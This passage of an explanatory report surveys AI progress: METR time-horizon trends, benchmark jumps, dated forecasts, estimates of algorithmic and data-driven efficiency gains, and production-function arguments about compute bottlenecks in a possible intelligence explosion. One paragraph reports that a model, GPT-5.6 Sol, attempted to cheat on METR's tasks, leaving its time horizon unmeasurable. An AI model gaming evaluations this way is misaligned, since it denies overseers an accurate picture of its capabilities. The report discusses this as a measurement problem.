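| January 2026, models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first figure is from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the next two are from METR (2026). The last is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. The middle rows show that changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

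The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI models, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated progress while models' time horizons were in the easy range, but GPT-5's was already past it, and growth has stayed fast since.

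Very long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. In January 2026, METR's task set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

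Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also tested judgement, with less impressive results. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

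METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast time horizons are growing than of any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The data can therefore show a change of pace over several years, but not whether one recent model was a jump in capability.

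### Steep gains on single tests

Results on individual benchmarks look far more abrupt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the September 2026 model with its predecessor from July and with Anthropic's models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar environments) | 7.8% | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | 78.5% | 100% | 70% |
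| ExploitGym (the same kind of skill) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore an environment and work out its rules, GPT-6 Astra scored 92 points higher than OpenAI's previous model but 70 points higher than Claude Opus 5, which came out between the two. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with two changed settings, which may account for some of the gain. OpenAI says these settings better reflect real use and don't specifically target this test. On the science tasks, most of the apparent jump disappears when GPT-6 Astra is compared with Claude Fable 5.1. On the broad index of many tests in the last row, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its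 predecessor.

The formula behind the ECI shows how one modest improvement can produce all these patterns. Suppose a model's capability rises from 155 to 161, which takes about five months on the current trend, and it takes four imaginary tests:

| Test | Difficulty D | Steepness s | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of very mixed difficulty | 158 | 0.1 | 43% | 57% |
| Tasks of nearly equal difficulty | 158 | 1.0 | 5% | 95% |
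| Old, easy test | 140 | 0.3 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Very hard test | 180 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Results on the second test would make headlines, even though the model improved by the same amount in every row. ARC-AGI-3 may be like the second test, with levels that all depend on the same few skills. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which can't measure ability beyond that level, so the true gain there could be larger than 21.5 points.

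Narrow measures tended to jump in AI Impacts' data too. Grace counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend for single features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. Some jumps happened because another quality passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but the record average speed for crossing the Atlantic did not change until they could fly that far, and then it rose fourfold at once.

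Some steep results are still real. Older software flaws may have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits on its number of steps. The set is small, but even compared with Sol's higher score, Astra's is a threefold improvement in exploiting newly found flaws, which matters to anyone defending software regardless of how the average across many tests changes. Yudkowsky's expectation fits this kind of ability better than it fits the broad indices.

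### The record of dated forecasts

Before September 2024, no laboratory seems to have published a forecast that progress would accelerate. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and coding results, not the pace of the field. Christiano and Yudkowsky did record one relevant disagreement in early 2022, when Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This counts only modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had also thought it could easily not happen.

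After reasoning models appeared, some forecasters overestimated how fast AI would progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over 2 hours. AI 2027, a scenario published by forecasters in April 2025, also overestimated early progress. Readers in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that it predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the actual figure was 75%.

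Progress then outpaced forecasts that extended the trend. In March 2025 METR calculated that models would manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years, which meant March 2027 at the earliest. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that length in 2026, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The latest estimate of 3.3 doublings a year is within the range of one to four that METR had given.

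In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

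An early projection of the ECI did better. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier was improving each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 12.4 points on the current scale. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate gives 162.4 for August 2026, and the best score by then was 162.5. Epoch AI made the estimate after the bend, so the projection assumed that the new slope would last. On the same assumption, Epoch AI's later fit gives 170 for a record set at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. A score well above that would be a jump by this measure.

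Laboratories have begun to track the slope. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses a private version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic includes about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, then fits two connected lines and compares their slopes. This method can detect an acceleration only after enough models have appeared on the steeper line.

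METR has since detected an acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and places it several months ahead of AI 2027. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

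The public ECI scores give a rough comparison. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, and by 22 a year from then until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released no higher-scoring model by the end of August, and including the months after June lowers the second rate to 17. Progress therefore sped up by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.7, which is compatible with METR's range but below its central estimate.

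According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold.

### More compute or new methods

Training compute does not explain the acceleration in 2024, because Epoch AI estimates that it grew fivefold each year both before and after. At that rate, the two ECI slopes amount to about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute before reasoning models appeared and about 20 points afterward.

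Two DeepSeek models show the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning more directly. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has an ECI of 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, added this training to the same pretrained model and scores 139.7. The gain equals about a year of progress on the old trend and required no new pretraining. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, came out a month after R1 and scores only 137.6.

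The new method also gave laboratories new uses for compute. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models arrived within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning and longer answers, both of which need more chips. The first gains took little compute, but some of the faster progress since then may reflect how quickly laboratories expanded reinforcement learning. Larger runs alone did not produce a visible jump in 2025. ryan_greenblatt noted that several models much bigger than GPT-4 had appeared by August, but progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate.

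Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from better methods, if METR is right that AI systems doing research caused most of it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find. GPT-6 Astra can't help separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, because OpenAI invested heavily in both for that model.

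## How much progress comes without more compute

GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although it took less compute to train. Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress, but it also includes better data.

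### Effective compute

Suppose a laboratory trains models of several sizes with its current methods, and their capability K rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute C:

K = 10 × log₁₀(C) − 120

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then gives a model with 130 points. Now suppose a new method makes every run three times as efficient, so that a run with compute C does as well as a run with 3C did before:

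K = 10 × log₁₀(3C) − 120

On a graph of capability against compute, the whole line moves to the left by a factor of 3. The laboratory can get its 130 points with a third of the compute, or it can spend 10²⁵ FLOP again and get 134.8 points. With the old method, that score would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which researchers call the effective compute of the new run:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

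Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth rates multiply. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and efficiency accounts for 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, its share is 59%.

Published estimates of the share vary even more. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects several, from 5–40% in a statistical analysis by Epoch AI to about 50% in an informal estimate by Anson Ho, who led that analysis. Ho's estimate is higher partly because it accounts for post-training.

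### Estimates of the yearly gain

One way to measure software progress is to track the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given level of capability. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho instead compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The latter does far better on MMLU. Based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models, he estimates that compute efficiency grew 2 to 5 times per year.

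Few models reach the same level of performance, so estimating the rate of progress from a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month's progress, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. The gap in compute arose because the two companies were using different methods at the same time.

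The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of capability chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu show that the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, which only the best recent models could manage, it halved every 0.67 months, equivalent to an almost 250,000-fold reduction per year.

The alternative is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date across many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. Its central estimate, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, based on 231 models. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a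 year, which later work usually rounds to 3. The 2024 paper also concluded that growing compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

This approach uses far more data, but its result depends on the formula. Ho's formula assumes that software improves at a steady exponential rate and is equally good at every laboratory on a given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, has pointed out that this could bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the methods' effect is attributed to compute, and the estimate of software progress is too low. It is too high if laboratories with little compute compensate with better methods. Whitfill's correction could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

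Several later studies used broader measures of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI estimated software progress with the framework that produces the ECI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made another statistical estimate that year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, tracked the least compute needed to reach many levels of capability. The weighted average of its estimates was 60× per year, and the median was 16×.

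| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Epoch AI, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI, 2025, direct observation | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Epoch AI, 2025, simple regression | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2–40 |
| MIRI, 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2–200 |
| Ho's essay, 2026, overall guess | 10 times | 2–50 |

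(The last two ranges are 80% intervals. The range for the 2024 study comes from updated data and is wider than the one originally published.)

The ranges are wide mainly because outsiders lack data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to compare models over many years. Even less is public about post-training compute, so the estimates capture that part of development poorly. Companies may also train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to other work, which would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho puts little trust in any single number, but he thinks severalfold software progress each year is likely because the results of different approaches are all consistent with it.

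Some estimates of algorithmic progress appear to agree but measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar rates, including a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running models to reach a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. That rate need not match the rate for training, because a small model trained on a great deal of text can be cheap to run but expensive to train.

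### Gains that grow with compute

If training efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been trained about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Ho notes that their designs are not that different. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

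They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss:

| Improvement | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87 times |
| Newer way of encoding the position of each token | 1.44 times |
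| Newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.43 implied by the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

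Their experiments and published estimates together explained a gain of less than 100 times, but the rate Ho and colleagues had found implied a gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. To reach the same loss as a transformer, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

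The fitted scaling laws show why the gap widens. With C as training compute, the loss above an assumed irreducible level of 1.9 is

transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Dividing by C gives the transformer's advantage, which grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4:

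| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute the LSTM needs, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 |
| 10²³ | about 8,000 |

Gundlach and colleagues combined this with the other improvements and extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifteenth of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. At that scale, the total advantage over an LSTM was a factor of 21,400. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 846, and moving from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of almost 10. The benefit of Chinchilla's split also grows with compute, because the shortage of text under Kaplan's split worsens as models get larger. The remaining improvements together contributed a factor of about 2.5.

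Measured software progress is partly a product of growing compute. If laboratories invented nothing new but kept training larger transformers of the current kind, their models would become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs of equal performance, but no more efficient relative to ordinary transformers. Measuring progress from an old baseline would therefore show steady improvement even if all of it came from using one invention at larger sizes.

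If training compute had stayed fixed, the gains would have been much smaller. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was only a factor of 155, or a factor of 1.58 a year.

Gundlach compared that rate with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Relative to GPT-2, released in 2019, the entries imply a gain of 1.6 times a year with model size and data held fixed. This is close to his rate, but for 2019 to 2023 alone, the speedrun implies a total gain of 6.8 times, while his experiments imply 2.9. He suspects that his earlier study missed some innovations, and that some speedrun tricks help only at that size or in that competition.

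### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure of over 20,000 times depends on extending the fitted curves by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues later revised their total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930 times to 3,360 times. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

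That calculation doesn't cover every source of error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM hyperparameters might narrow the gap. The share credited to Chinchilla's split also relies on the original constants of the 2022 formula. The corrected constants would probably reduce that share, as they reduced the estimate of compute wasted on Gopher.

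The claim that large gains depend on scale is safer than any of these totals. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated this dependence, since they counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x gain. Two other studies found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size conflict. One put it at 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

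*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until more chips arrived. But evidence from the past may overstate how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. While compute budgets were growing severalfold each year, researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work well in larger runs. With a fixed budget, they would presumably look for different methods.

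### Better data

The other explanation for fast software progress is that laboratories train on better text, an argument Ho credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Laboratories trained early models on web pages with little filtering. They now filter and rewrite their data, generate more with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also pay heavily for data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, has had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending shows that laboratories value good data, but not how much training compute it saves.

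*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) compares the gains from newer training text with those from newer model recipes. The team chose a published recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Because losses on different text aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

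Multiplying the two would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured gain from changing both was only about 15-fold over the six years (1.57 times a year). So the effects overlapped a good deal when measured in compute, although they mostly added up when measured in benchmark scores.

This is good evidence that data mattered more than model design for small models and simple questions. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, since the largest runs tested used about 1/300,000 of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once there was enough compute. Many changes in model design also keep large runs stable, a benefit that tests on small models can't detect.

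The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText. The team thinks this is because such material helps little with questions in ordinary English. It might have done better on a programming benchmark.

Gundlach questions how much of the gain comes from data quality. The researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag using fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages, while GPT-2 had used about 100 billion tokens. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small collection many times, so some of the reduction came from using a larger collection without repeats, which OpenAI could have done in 2019 without better text. Gundlach guesses that quality alone accounted for a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period.

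Ho wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement, unlike methods that help only in larger training runs.

### Compute spent on another model

Some efficiency gains are overstated because they leave out the compute used to train another model. In distillation, a laboratory trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the student's training run, that is an efficiency gain of about 33 times. But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of the compute used to train BERT alone.

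DeepSeek's distilled models show how far the method can go. The company used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Ho compared their scores in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
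| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP on top of its own pretraining, or about 1/5,000 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates went into R1.

The amount of pretraining compute that distillation appears to save depends on the test. It cut the compute needed by several orders of magnitude as measured by MATH, but only severalfold as measured by GPQA. Ho tentatively guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though other improvements also contributed.

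Synthetic data can hide compute in the same way, because the model that generates it also had to be trained. This matters most for estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. A company behind the frontier can save that compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, but a company at the frontier would have to train the stronger model first, so its progress at fixed compute is probably slower than these estimates suggest. Distillation can't fully explain the fast progress measured, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

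### Gains from post-training

The best-known post-training gain is reasoning. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models did as well on GPQA and MATH as ordinary models with about ten times the pretraining compute. By their estimate, reasoning was as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. The comparison leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to write long answers.

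There is no reliable estimate of how fast AI improves each year without more compute. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year for post-training, without explaining it. An earlier study by Davidson and colleagues estimated that individual techniques usually gave gains of 5 to 30 times, but a few large gains from separate techniques don't establish a trend.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's benefit grows with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks its benefit probably grows too, partly because small models level off at lower scores than large ones. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages that also affect the result, and because researchers have no agreed way to measure how well its benefits carry over to unfamiliar tasks, which may be where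 it matters most.

METR assessed the recent, rough doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to a summary by Globaia. However, training compute was still growing, and so was Anthropic's total spending on compute, so its researchers probably had more compute for experiments too.

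## Whether better researchers can make up for scarce compute

Anthropic's researchers had more help from AI systems and probably more compute, so the company's recent acceleration doesn't show what either would achieve alone. Separating the two effects matters because a laboratory can add AI researchers much faster than it can build data centres. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Models write roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so these chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers once models are good enough. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ today.

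If such a workforce kept improving the software it ran on, progress might keep accelerating without any new chips, which is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. Whether this can happen depends partly on how much today's chips would let millions of researchers learn from experiments.

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For research that uses compute K and labour L, a common choice is

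F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and the formula assumes that it stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and K^γ × L^(1−γ) takes its place.)

Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so research effort is also 1. Now multiply labour by 100 and leave compute alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and

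F = [0.5 + 0.5/100]^(−1) ≈ 1.98

Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

The effect of adding researchers when compute is scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and more labour increases progress only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

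### What laboratories' hiring and spending suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals the elasticity:

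compute per employee ∝ (wage / price of compute)^σ

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58, it uses 6 times as much.

The estimate was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor, so compute took a growing share of their spending.

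However, a given amount of compute may pay for fewer useful experiments as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version in which the input is E, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x stands for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. With E as the input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bus drivers and buses, and 100 times as many researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

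The two versions give different results because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The price of raw compute fell relative to wages, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as buyers do when something gets more expensive and they can't replace it.

Adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the estimated elasticity. This is one statistical point in favour of the near-frontier version, because the estimate should not have changed if raw compute were the right input.

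The data for the near-frontier version are worse, though. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year.

An error in the level of this ratio does not affect the estimated elasticity. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same year suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs, which would make the ratio almost 30 times too low. But multiplying every observation by 30 changes only the constant in the formula, because the elasticity depends on how compute per employee changes with prices.

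A change over time in the ratio of research compute to training compute would bias the estimated elasticity. An elasticity of 2.58 means that compute per employee grows 380-fold when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If research compute had fallen tenfold relative to training compute over the same period, the true growth would be 38-fold and the true elasticity 1.58. If it had risen tenfold, the true elasticity would be 3.58.

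The problem is more serious for the near-frontier version, because a constant ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant when x is fixed. The data then contain no variation in the input that Whitfill and Wu wanted to study. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. It also fits the data suspiciously well, partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

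The figure of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, it implies that 100 times the labour would produce about 7 times the research effort, compared with 35 times at 2.58, and that no amount of extra labour could raise research effort more than around 300 times.

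### What better extrapolation would change

Suppose a laboratory has just enough research compute for one frontier-sized run. It can run one useful experiment if only full-size experiments are informative, but 1,000 if experiments at 1/1,000 of that size are equally informative. In the second case, x is 1,000.

Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so its value affects neither their estimates nor the conditions for an intelligence explosion. If x can rise, compute may stop being a limit even when the elasticity is zero. Suppose this laboratory has just enough researchers to run its 1,000 experiments. A hundred times as many researchers would add nothing if the experiments stayed the same size. But if they found a way to get the same answers from experiments a tenth as large, the laboratory could run 10,000 on the same chips, and its research effort would rise tenfold.

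The value of x also depends on what the researchers want to know. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, so x was at least 10,000 for that question. When researchers choose between datasets, tests with 2% of the target's compute were right four times in five, so x is about 50 if the laboratory can accept being wrong one time in five. The best-tested forecasts of reinforcement learning use a third or a half of the same run, so x is only 2 or 3. x may be close to 1 for an ability that no small model shows.

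A laboratory therefore can't solve the problem just by improving the forecasts it already makes well. If it spends half its research compute on loss forecasts and half on reinforcement learning, cutting the compute for loss forecasts by 90% frees at most 45% of the total. Moving that compute to reinforcement learning would not quite double the number of experiments there. If the laboratory could instead extrapolate from reinforcement-learning runs a tenth as large, it could run ten times as many with the compute it already spends on them.

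### Davidson's case that compute binds late

Tom Davidson of Forethought uses the same production function but treats its output as the pace of software progress. He was responding to an argument from Epoch AI, which had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1:

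| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (manufacturing) | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | None |

Varying the elasticity across Davidson's range changes the result by less than a factor of 2 with 100 times as much labour, but by a factor of 16 with 100,000 times as much. He therefore expects compute to limit an intelligence explosion mainly in its later stages.

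He gives several reasons for choosing a higher elasticity than in manufacturing. Economists usually observe only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, so nobody has tested the formula near a thousandfold increase. Most studies also cover short periods, but over longer periods firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't by themselves show that the true figure is higher. Finding out which reorganisation of research works might also take experiments.

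Economic data also cover the number of workers but not how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times as fast. The sample is tiny, though, and the best researchers may owe some of their success to getting more compute than their colleagues.

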